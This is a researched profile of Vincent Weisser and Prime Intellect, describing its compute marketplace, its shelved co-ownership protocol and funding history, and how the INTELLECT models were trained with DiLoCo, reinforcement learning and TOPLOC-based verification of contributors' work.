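# Vincent Weisser and Prime Intellect: training open AI models on computers around the world

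## Who Vincent Weisser is and what Prime Intellect set out to build

Vincent Weisser is co-founder and chief executive of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and sells tools for training AI models. He and the other founder, Johannes Hagemann, introduced the company in April 2024 with a larger aim. They wanted people anywhere to pool their computers, train advanced AI models together and share ownership of the results. The technical part of that aim is decentralized training, which means training one model on machines in different places, with different owners, linked by ordinary internet connections. Large AI companies mostly train in data centers where fast cables join thousands of chips. A method that worked without such data centers would let more people make advanced models and make it harder for governments to control who does.

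Prime Intellect has since trained several models that anyone can download, and in July 2026 investors valued it at $1 billion. The shared ownership got only as far as a test version.

### From decentralized science to AI

Weisser came to AI by way of cryptocurrency and the funding of biology. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, a conference profile from 2026, Weisser studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences, co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange dex.blue, and then helped build projects around VitaDAO, among them a fellowship program and a Longevity Prize. VitaDAO is a "decentralized autonomous organization": its members pool money and use digital tokens to vote on how to spend it, in this case on research into aging. CoinFund, a venture firm that later backed Prime Intellect, wrote in *Democratizing access to AI development* that Weisser helped start VitaDAO and went on to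 lead product and AI at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in drug research. Weisser also took part in Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro in 2023 that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, initiated. The talks in Foresight Institute's *Vincent Weisser* mark the change of subject: "Why Decentralize Science?" in 2023, "Can AGI Solve Science?" in 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system that matches people across most intellectual work.)

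Like these projects, the new company asked people to pool their resources, but this time for AI. In its founding announcement, Prime Intellect (2024) invited anyone to contribute "compute, capital and code" to open AI models and share in their ownership, much as VitaDAO's members fund research and make decisions about it together. Molecule's founders, Tyler Golato and Paul Kohlhaas, also invested in the company's first funding round.

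Joint interviews and publication credits indicate that the company's plan and the public case for it are largely Weisser's, while Hagemann and the engineers built the training systems. Hagemann had previously built software for training models across many machines at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. In the interviews, Hagemann explains how the training works, and Weisser talks about markets, ownership and regulation. The technical reports on INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, the company's first two large training runs, do not list Weisser as an author, though the later report on INTELLECT-3 does. AI Engineer credits Weisser with co-authoring the "release" of INTELLECT-1, but that was the blog announcement. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, attributes that post to "Vincent", along with the post that opened the compute marketplace and a 3,000-word survey of distributed training methods from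 April 2024.

### How a model is trained

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to improve the output.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. When many machines share the work, the standard method combines their adjustments at every step, so pretraining normally needs very fast connections between them.

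In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems. A checker scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference (running the model without changing it). Machines can do this with little communication between them, so RL suits scattered hardware better.

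A node is one server in a training run. Here it usually holds eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others can repeat the training.

### The four-part plan

The founding announcement set out a four-step "masterplan", which the founders went through again in early 2025 on a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz, in an episode titled *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*. The first step was a worldwide market for computing power, and the second was software for training a model across machines in different places. Third, the company and outside contributors would use these to train open models in fields where they could do the most good. Labenz emphasized science when he summarized the plan. The last step was a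 protocol through which contributors would own the models collectively.

Weisser had an economic reason for joining the steps. The price of computing power varies by place and changes constantly, and some capacity is always idle. Software that can train a model across several sites lets a developer move to wherever computing power is cheapest, whereas an ordinary training run is tied to one building. Owners of idle machines could use them to help train an open model, and the protocol would give them an incentive to do so.

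By the time of the interview, the company had produced results on the first three. Its market was renting out Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU, for $1.49 an hour. Its software had trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents, and a collaboration had produced METAGENE-1, a model for spotting pandemics early. Labenz noted that the protocol "still remains in front of them".

### A market for computing power

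Weisser and Hagemann began with the market because AI developers could not get chips. Weisser said that at the height of the shortage, a startup that wanted a thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors had to sign a two-year contract, whereas by early 2025 it could rent them on demand. Supply had grown, but it was now spread across hundreds of clouds and thousands of data centers. According to Weisser, Nvidia steered many of its processors to smaller clouds because Google and Amazon, two of its biggest customers, also design competing chips. A developer who needed 200 GPUs right away had no easy way to see who had them. Weisser said even two-person startups were writing their own programs to query one provider after another.

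On 1 July 2024, Prime Intellect opened a "compute exchange" to the public, which put the offers behind a single interface. Sellers ranged from the largest cloud companies to startups that had bought more capacity than they could use and, in the early days, a few billionaires with tens of thousands of spare chips. The company bought few GPUs itself. "We're not a hotel, we're more like Airbnb," Weisser told Labenz, contrasting Prime Intellect with firms that borrow billions to buy chips and then borrow again against them. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, had reported a similar description from Weisser a year earlier, in which customers rated each provider's speed and reliability "like finding a flight or hotel".

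Such a market can lower prices and widen access without any decentralized training, since a customer can rent machines that are all in the same building. It was also less open to people with small computers than the slogans implied. Weisser spoke of anyone in the world contributing a computer, but Hagemann said in the same conversation that the training runs needed whole nodes of data-center GPUs because of the memory involved. He said smaller consumer cards were useful mainly for generating synthetic data, which is text written by models to train other models.

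### The protocol, the foundation and the token

The last step was closest to Weisser's earlier work. A protocol in this sense is a common set of rules that anyone's software can follow without asking permission. The template was Ethereum, a blockchain network that records ownership and runs programs without a central operator. A nonprofit foundation supports its development. Weisser explained that Prime Intellect was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation, but that a nonprofit foundation would govern the network and the company would become one contributor among many. People who contributed computing power, code or money would receive a share of the models and a say in how they developed. The 2024 announcement added "programmable licenses" as a way for models to earn money.

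Labenz asked whether there would be a token, a tradable digital claim. Weisser said the goal was a "fully tokenized" system but declined to give a timeline. He argued that money backed by computing power would be a harder currency than government money or Bitcoin. CoinFund had said more bluntly in 2024 that developers would "list and tokenize their models" and that computing power would become a tokenized commodity. Nobody had yet received a token, and contributors, who had so far provided machines rather than money, were in Weisser's words "more like friends and sponsors".

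It was never clear what a share would be worth, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its owners. Income would have to come from elsewhere, such as licenses, or agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) that earn money for their holders. Weisser mentioned such agents but said the company was still working out the details.

Prime Intellect has built part of the protocol. The 2025 *INTELLECT-2 Technical Report* lists a "Protocol Testnet", a trial network for coordinating machines from many contributors, among the components of that run. In the published code, workers supply computing power, an orchestrator assigns jobs, validators check the workers with random challenges, and contracts on an Ethereum-type blockchain keep the accounts. *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, an undated essay on a personal website and so a weak source, places the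 testnet on Base, a blockchain run by the exchange Coinbase, and describes a token that would give holders votes and a claim on the models.

Work on the protocol then seems to have stopped. As of December 2025, Prime Intellect had last updated the protocol's public code on 23 July that year and the blockchain contracts on 6 July. The company's description of itself changed too. When it raised $15 million in early 2025, the crypto news site ChainCatcher said it was building "a peer-to-peer protocol focused on computation and intelligence", in *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025). The company's own announcement, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), is dated 28 February 2025, but by April 2026 its text didn't mention a protocol and described only a platform to "train, evaluate, and deploy agentic models". Its list of investors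 also omitted two people with crypto backgrounds whom ChainCatcher had named, Balaji Srinivasan and Sandeep Nailwal. The company most likely rewrote the post, though ChainCatcher may have taken its wording from elsewhere.

Neither the foundation nor the token appears in the company's July 2026 funding announcement or on its homepage at the end of November. Their absence is not a formal cancellation, and the code is still available for anyone to use, but there is no sign that contributors to the INTELLECT models own any part of them.

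### The business in 2026

Prime Intellect's investors changed along with its plan. Two crypto funds, Distributed Global and CoinFund, led the $5.5 million seed round in April 2024, and Prime Intellect (2024) said in its press release that the money was for the protocol and for co-ownership of models. Founders Fund, a general technology investor, led the $15 million round. In the next round, in July 2026, the company raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, as Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) reported. Radical Ventures led that round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part. Eighteen months before Nvidia invested, Weisser had told Labenz that Prime Intellect planned to help commoditize the software that protects Nvidia's profit margins.

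The company reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) when it announced the round in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. It did not break down the revenue by product. Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*, lists GPU rental, managed training, inference and sandboxes (sealed-off computers where AI agents can safely run code).

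The company now mainly sells customization. Developers often adapt an existing open model, and SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes a cloud platform for doing this. The company argues that one stage of training, pretraining, "concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs", while another, reinforcement learning, is cheap enough for an ordinary firm to do on its own tasks. Its main example is Ramp, a finance software company, which used the platform to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. By the company's figures, the model was 4% more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at this task and 27% faster.

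Prime Intellect released Prime Agent, a program that lets AI models carry out long coding jobs, in August 2026. It had passed 300,000 downloads by October, according to Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*. They also describe how the program rewrote itself in Rust, a different programming language, over two weeks. More than 2,000 agents worked on the rewrite, with separate agents planning, writing, reviewing and testing each piece, while the engineers mostly set up the checks. On 14 October the company bought Moondream, a startup that makes AI models for images. Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, reported that Prime Intellect mainly wanted Moondream's technology for running models faster, and that the startup's founders, Jay Allen and Vik Korrapati, would lead Prime Intellect's inference work.

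Three of the four parts of the plan continue in altered form. The market still operates, and customers with reserved clusters can put their unused capacity back on it. But Prime Intellect now also advertises models running on "Prime's GPUs" and clusters that its own staff operate, and Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls it a "neocloud," the trade's word for a new cloud company specializing in AI chips. The training software is still open source and now centers on reinforcement learning. The company also still releases open models, and it published the weights, data and code for *INTELLECT-3* (2025) together. Science is now a minor part of the plan, and the July 2026 announcement describes it as work for AI agents to automate.

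Prime Intellect has replaced the fourth part, collective ownership, with nearly the opposite. Its homepage slogan in November 2026 was "Own Your Intelligence", where "your" refers to a single firm with a private model trained on data that never leaves the firm's control.

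## How INTELLECT-1 was trained across three continents, and how far the method can scale

In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on servers in North America, Europe and Asia that exchanged data over the internet. Even when spread across all three continents, the servers spent 83% of their time computing, so slow connections did not prevent pretraining at this size. The run provides much less evidence about whether pooled machines can match the largest AI companies, whose models take thousands of times more computing to train.

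### Why training needs fast links, and how DiLoCo avoids them

In ordinary training, many chips hold copies of the same model. Each copy processes different text and produces a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each weight. The chips then average their gradients and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. They do this several times per second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Data centers can do this because the links between their servers carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. The servers behind INTELLECT-1 had between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, around a thousand times less.

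DiLoCo makes these exchanges rare. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method at Google DeepMind. Every node starts a round with the same weights, θ. It then trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of "inner" steps, often several hundred, using AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights. By the end of the round the copies have drifted apart. Node i subtracts its new weights, θᵢ, from the weights it started with, which gives its pseudo-gradient, and the k nodes average their results:

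Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to update θ once, and all nodes begin the next round from the updated θ. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With the outer step size of 0.7 that Prime Intellect used, the weight moves by 0.7 × 0.08, to 0.944. In practice it moves further because the outer optimizer has momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' updates. Douillard and colleagues found that simply averaging the nodes' weights worked poorly.

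The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with only 150 million parameters on eight nodes, with 500 inner steps per round. DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than ordinary training with the same data and computing, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 compared with 15.30. Lower perplexity means a model predicts unseen text better. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters.

Prime Intellect's engineers reproduced the experiment the next year and published their code. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) reported a perplexity of 13.73 with eight nodes, against 13.68 for ordinary training. The gap was wider for a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on four nodes. Ordinary training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the nodes exchanged results every 125 steps and 11.14 when they did so every 500. The engineers also trained the larger model on servers in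 Canada, Finland and two American states, connected at 127 to 935 megabits per second. The servers worked alone for about 67 minutes, exchanged results for five, and were computing 90–95% of the time. However, adding nodes did not reliably speed up training. When the engineers halved the length of the small experiment, eight nodes produced a much worse model than ordinary training did.

### The arithmetic for 10 billion parameters

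A full set of corrections for INTELLECT-1 contains 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. The nodes passed their numbers around a ring, each adding its own to what it received, and then passed the finished sums around again. Each node therefore had to send about twice the full amount, or 80 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes at 500 megabits per second. One step of computing took about 23 seconds, so if the nodes had exchanged corrections after every step, the chips would have been computing less than 2% of the time.

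According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the nodes cut traffic 400-fold by exchanging pseudo-gradients only every 100 steps and sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32. At 500 megabits per second, an exchange takes about 5 minutes, after 38 minutes of computing. To limit rounding errors, each node rounded numbers only for sending and added them at full precision.

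The measured times were close to this estimate. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when the ring also included Asia. The nodes therefore spent 96%, 86% and 83% of their time computing. Some of the global exchanges took twice as long as the median because internet links slowed unpredictably.

### The run

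The training software, PRIME, had to work over these links and with machines that joined or left during the run. A background program kept measuring the connections and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. New nodes copied the current weights from an existing one, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The engineers paused the whole run during the copying, because new nodes that caught up in the background made slightly worse predictions at first.

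Pretraining lasted 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024, and covered 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run began with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14, with 112 Nvidia H100 GPUs in total. Thirty contributors supplied the machines, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and several individuals who gave only pseudonyms. Training continued when single nodes left, but after 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the engineers restarted from a saved checkpoint.

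### What the benchmarks can and cannot show

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with older models of similar size. The closest matches are LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta trained centrally on the same number of tokens and released in 2023.

| Test (% correct) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 37.5 | 35.1 | 46.9 |
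| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.1 | 50.4 | 56.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 72.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scores between the two models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, as its 10 billion parameters would suggest, though closer to the smaller one. On HellaSwag it scores below both. It's hard to say how much of this is due to DiLoCo, since the models were also trained on different text. To isolate DiLoCo's effect, Prime Intellect would have had to train the same model on the same data in one data center, which it did not do.

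Other evidence suggests the penalty was modest. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google made controlled comparisons in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's prediction error was 0.19% lower than ordinary training's with two copies of the model, and 0.29% higher with four. The penalty grew with the number of copies but shrank as models got larger. With eight copies, it fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 copies and exchanged results less than a third as often, so its penalty was probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

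Small differences in prediction error can also amount to a large loss of computation. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, calculates from the Google results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. On Epoch AI's general scale of ability, INTELLECT-1 scores level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation.

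The chat version of INTELLECT-1 is weaker evidence for decentralized training than the base model because it also learned from Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained in the conventional way. The engineers and Arcee AI fine-tuned INTELLECT-1 on curated examples, merged several versions, and trained it to imitate the probabilities that Llama assigned to each possible next token. Its score rose from 37.5% to 49.9% on MMLU and from 8.1% to 38.6% on a set of school math problems.

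### How far behind the frontier pooled machines are

A common rule estimates that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²² operations for INTELLECT-1. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 is at the bottom of that range, so its gap was wider. The gap has presumably grown, because Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was increasing about fivefold a year.

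Several rivals have since surpassed INTELLECT-1 in size or openness. The table compares them with Marin, an open project that trains in an ordinary data center. Where the developers gave no figure, I estimated it using the six-operations rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors' servers |
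| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40B | 1.2T | 3 × 10²³ | Approved contributors' servers |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72B | 1.1T | 5 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6B | 0.5T | 3 × 10²² | Mostly consumer GPUs, open to anyone |
| Marin 535B (Stanford and Open Athena) | 535B | 18T | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | One operator's data-center systems |

Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, and frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. But 20-fold growth would have required a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, and the best-documented runs of that year fell far short.

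### Bandwidth and memory

Skeptics usually raise bandwidth first. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* describes, then disputes, the objection that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center and slow training accordingly. The best answer so far is Covenant-72B, a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that its nodes computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results in 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Each node sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its pseudo-gradient, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder to add to later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

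The model was also much better than its decentralized predecessors. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and an early checkpoint of Nous Research's Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would achieve on four-way multiple choice. LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained model from 2023 that had seen nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% on MMLU but did better than the new model on HellaSwag.

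Models several times larger would again strain the connections. Charles and colleagues simulated DiLoCo for a 405-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 100 steps. Keeping the chips busy half the time required 2 gigabits per second, which some of INTELLECT-1's links could supply, but keeping them busy 95% of the time required 34. Compression of the kind Covenant AI used should reduce the bandwidth needed considerably. Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't be the limiting factor any time soon, but warns that training becomes less efficient as nodes are added. By a rough extrapolation, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing as a central run to produce an equally good model.

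Memory is a harder problem for anyone who hopes to use ordinary computers. DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model and the optimizer's records. INTELLECT-1 therefore needed servers with eight H100s, and Covenant-72B needed servers with eight of the newer B200s. Both runs relied on contributors who already had access to data-center hardware.

Pluralis instead split the model itself across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each machine holds one of seven consecutive sections of the model and passes its results to a machine holding the next section. The engineers compressed these results about 100-fold so that home internet connections could carry them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that this kind of splitting needs less communication relative to computing as models grow. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took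 part, most of them with consumer GPUs. The run got 63% as much training from each unit of computing as a conventional H100 cluster would have. Unlike Prime Intellect, Pluralis also trained a reference model centrally, and the decentralized model's prediction error stayed close to that of the reference model.

However, Pluralis ran the first and last sections entirely on its own machines and kept four of its own in each of the others, for a total of 44 alongside about 60 contributed machines at any time. The run also used only half as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had two years earlier.

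Splitting the model might also solve a problem that Prime Intellect's ownership plan did not solve. If no participant ever has the complete weights, outsiders can't download the model and contributors could charge for its use, but the model would not be open-weight.

### Who would supply the machines

Jaghouar and colleagues cite Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggest that with the right incentives, pooled AI training could overtake any central facility. *gpt home why the future of training is decentralized*, from Gensyn, another company in the field, cites volunteer projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home.

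Epoch AI used these precedents to estimate how much decentralized networks could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the runs that produced GPT-4's generation of models. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Decentralized networks might therefore grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but Epoch AI concluded that they were unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

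The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous to me. Bitcoin miners earn something they can sell at once, and their machines hardly need to communicate. INTELLECT-1's contributors donated time on expensive servers, and the token they might have earned never appeared. Covenant AI could pay contributors through the Bittensor blockchain, and at least 70 participants joined during the run. But an average of only 17 contributed to each round, out of a maximum of 20, and the engineers had to extend the training schedule because turnout was lower than planned.

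Pluralis had the opposite experience. It capped the run at 60 outside machines, and 404 of the 612 computers that tried to join never got in. Some people are clearly willing to lend a gaming card. But the largest data centers hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and we can't infer much from a few hundred volunteers about whether a network could attract that much computing power.

Weisser has pointed out that the biggest AI companies are themselves spreading training over several sites. NVIDIA, for example, trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. But these companies own their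 sites and can pay for dedicated fiber between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) rightly treats this kind of training as separate from community training over the internet. The companies' multi-site training shows that distance is manageable, but it also gives the largest of them another way to stay ahead.

An open model can also be trained without scattered machines. Marin's developers publish their data, code and training logs as they go. Open Athena reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang donated the computing. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 45 times as many as INTELLECT-1. The donation made possible a larger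 run than any of the pooled ones, but it left the project dependent on a single donor.

Weisser also argues that models trained by reinforcement learning may need fewer parameters. A smaller model would fit on cheaper machines and take less time to send. Reinforcement learning already suited scattered hardware better than pretraining did, and Prime Intellect used it to train its next model, INTELLECT-2.

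## How INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 were trained by reinforcement learning

In spring 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors' machines around the world did about four-fifths of the computing, and a central cluster updated the weights. The model was only slightly better than the Alibaba model it started from. INTELLECT-3, which followed in November, improved much more on its starting model, but Prime Intellect trained it in a single cluster.

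### Why rollouts can come from anywhere

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into rollouts, the model's recorded attempts at tasks. A machine produces a rollout from the model's weights and a task, then sends back a file of text and scores. The machines don't exchange anything with each other, so a slow one doesn't hold up the rest. By contrast, the nodes that pretrained INTELLECT-1 all had to stop for minutes at a time to combine their results.

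Producing rollouts also takes less memory than training, because the machine doesn't need to store gradients or optimizer state. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect invited anyone with four RTX 3090 gaming cards to contribute. Together, the cards have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold INTELLECT-2's weights, which take up 62 gigabytes.

Few gaming cards may have been used to train INTELLECT-2. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), Weisser described a run on H100s and older A100s and said gaming cards would be used in the next one. He put the cost of computing at roughly $100,000.

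### One training cycle

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two main experiments run within two weeks, one with shorter answers and one with longer ones. In each cycle, the model attempted 256 math or programming problems 16 times each. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group of 16 and makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts got the same score, the model could learn nothing from them, so the software discarded the group and requested more attempts.

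Each cycle began when the training cluster finished updating the weights. SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's program for distributing large files, cut the new weights into pieces and sent them to relay servers, and the contributors' machines downloaded them from there. Sending 62 gigabytes to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. Each machine then checked that its copy was intact.

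The contributors' machines generated rollouts and uploaded them, and trusted validators usually checked the files within a minute. In the longer experiment, it took about 29 minutes after the broadcast to collect enough accepted rollouts. The training cluster used these to update the weights in eight small steps, which took 21 minutes, and then sent out the new weights.

The cluster trained on rollouts from weights that were two or more cycles old. If it had waited for rollouts from its newest weights, it would have been idle for 43 minutes after every 21 minutes of work. The engineers' software, PRIME-RL, ran training and rollouts as separate programs, so both could continue while the weights were in transit. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the training GPUs were hardly ever idle.

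Old rollouts could have made training worse, since the model was learning from attempts by an earlier version of itself. The engineers tested this by repeating an existing experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different delays. Even with rollouts four steps old, the model's scores rose as quickly as with no delay. However, this model was about a twentieth the size of INTELLECT-2, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,000 for INTELLECT-2. When the engineers tested eight-step delays in preparation for INTELLECT-3, training collapsed with one of the two algorithms they compared.

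### How TOPLOC checks a contributor's work

Contributors could save money by running a smaller model than the one they were supposed to use. TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lets a validator check which model produced a text without trusting the machine that ran it.

Before a language model picks a token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on the weights and all the preceding text. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine finds the 128 largest numbers in this list and treats each number and its position as a point. It then calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and submits the coefficients with the text. Only one polynomial of degree 127 or less fits the points, so 128 coefficients are enough to recover them. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the complete hidden states of 32 tokens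 in the smallest model tested.

A validator runs the correct model on the finished text, finds the 128 largest numbers, and checks whether the polynomial gives similar values at their positions. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The validator can process all the tokens at once because they already exist, while the contributor's machine had to produce them one by one.

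The values rarely match exactly, because different GPUs round numbers differently. TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. It compares the exponent of each number, which gives its approximate size, and then the remaining digits. A validator rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model honestly on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to always praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they substituted a different model.

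Making these records slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by only about 1%. Cryptographic proofs give a stronger guarantee but take far too long. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, one such method, would need about 23 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had written a 2,000-token answer.

TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes to a model, such as slight updates to its weights. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of change, so a contributor might be able to skip a download and keep using old weights. If the delay test's results hold for larger models, this would do little harm unless the weights were many steps old.

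### Other ways to cheat

A contributor could also generate an answer with a small model and then run the large model over it to produce valid TOPLOC records. To catch this, INTELLECT-2's validators checked the probability that the large model gave each token. When a model generates its own text, most tokens have a probability near 1. Text from a smaller model also contains a group of tokens with probabilities near 0.

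Long answers take more computation to produce, so contributors had a reason to cut them short. The validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with an end marker to which the model had assigned a probability above 10%. To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, the software chose the problems using a formula based on the contributor's address, the training step, and the number of files already submitted. The validators could repeat the calculation to check whether the problems matched.

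If a file failed any check, the validators rejected it, and the system "slashed" the contributor and removed the machine from the pool. On a blockchain, slashing usually means taking some or all of a deposit. Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), mentions only the removal, which was probably the more serious penalty because the network was a trial without a tradable token. Contributors didn't know which of their files the validators would sample, so they risked being caught if they cheated on any of them.

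The published checks seem to have left contributors one easy way to cheat, by marking wrong answers as correct. Contributors' machines scored their own rollouts, and validators checked that the scores were within the permitted range. For math problems, validators could have prevented this by rechecking the answers, which takes little computing.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many files the validators rejected, and don't report trying to fool the live system. The run shows that checking used few enough resources to be practical, but we don't know how well it would work against determined cheats.

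### How much of INTELLECT-2 was decentralized

Contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster. Unlike INTELLECT-1's contributors, they didn't need approval in advance. The worker program tested a machine, registered it on the blockchain and waited for an invitation from the orchestrator. Machines could leave at any time, and the orchestrator dropped any that stopped sending signals. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, mostly by online handles, two of which appear to belong to the company's engineers.

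The weight updates, the orchestrator, the directory of machines, and the relay servers were all centralized. The engineers considered letting contributors pass the weights directly to one another, but this would have revealed contributors' internet addresses and exposed them to attack. The engineers also planned to replace the orchestrator and directory with a peer-to-peer network, but work on the protocol seems to have stopped before they did.

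Alibaba had pretrained the starting model, QwQ-32B, and had already used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, so the contributors were refining a finished model.

### Small gains and unstable training

| Test (% score) | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 |
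| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 |

The gains were small. The largest in the table, 2.2 points, amounts to less than one problem on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, probably because it had trained only on math and programming. Its scores on the training tasks did rise significantly, which shows that the system worked. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B had little left to gain from more training of this kind and that a different starting model or better tasks would have helped.

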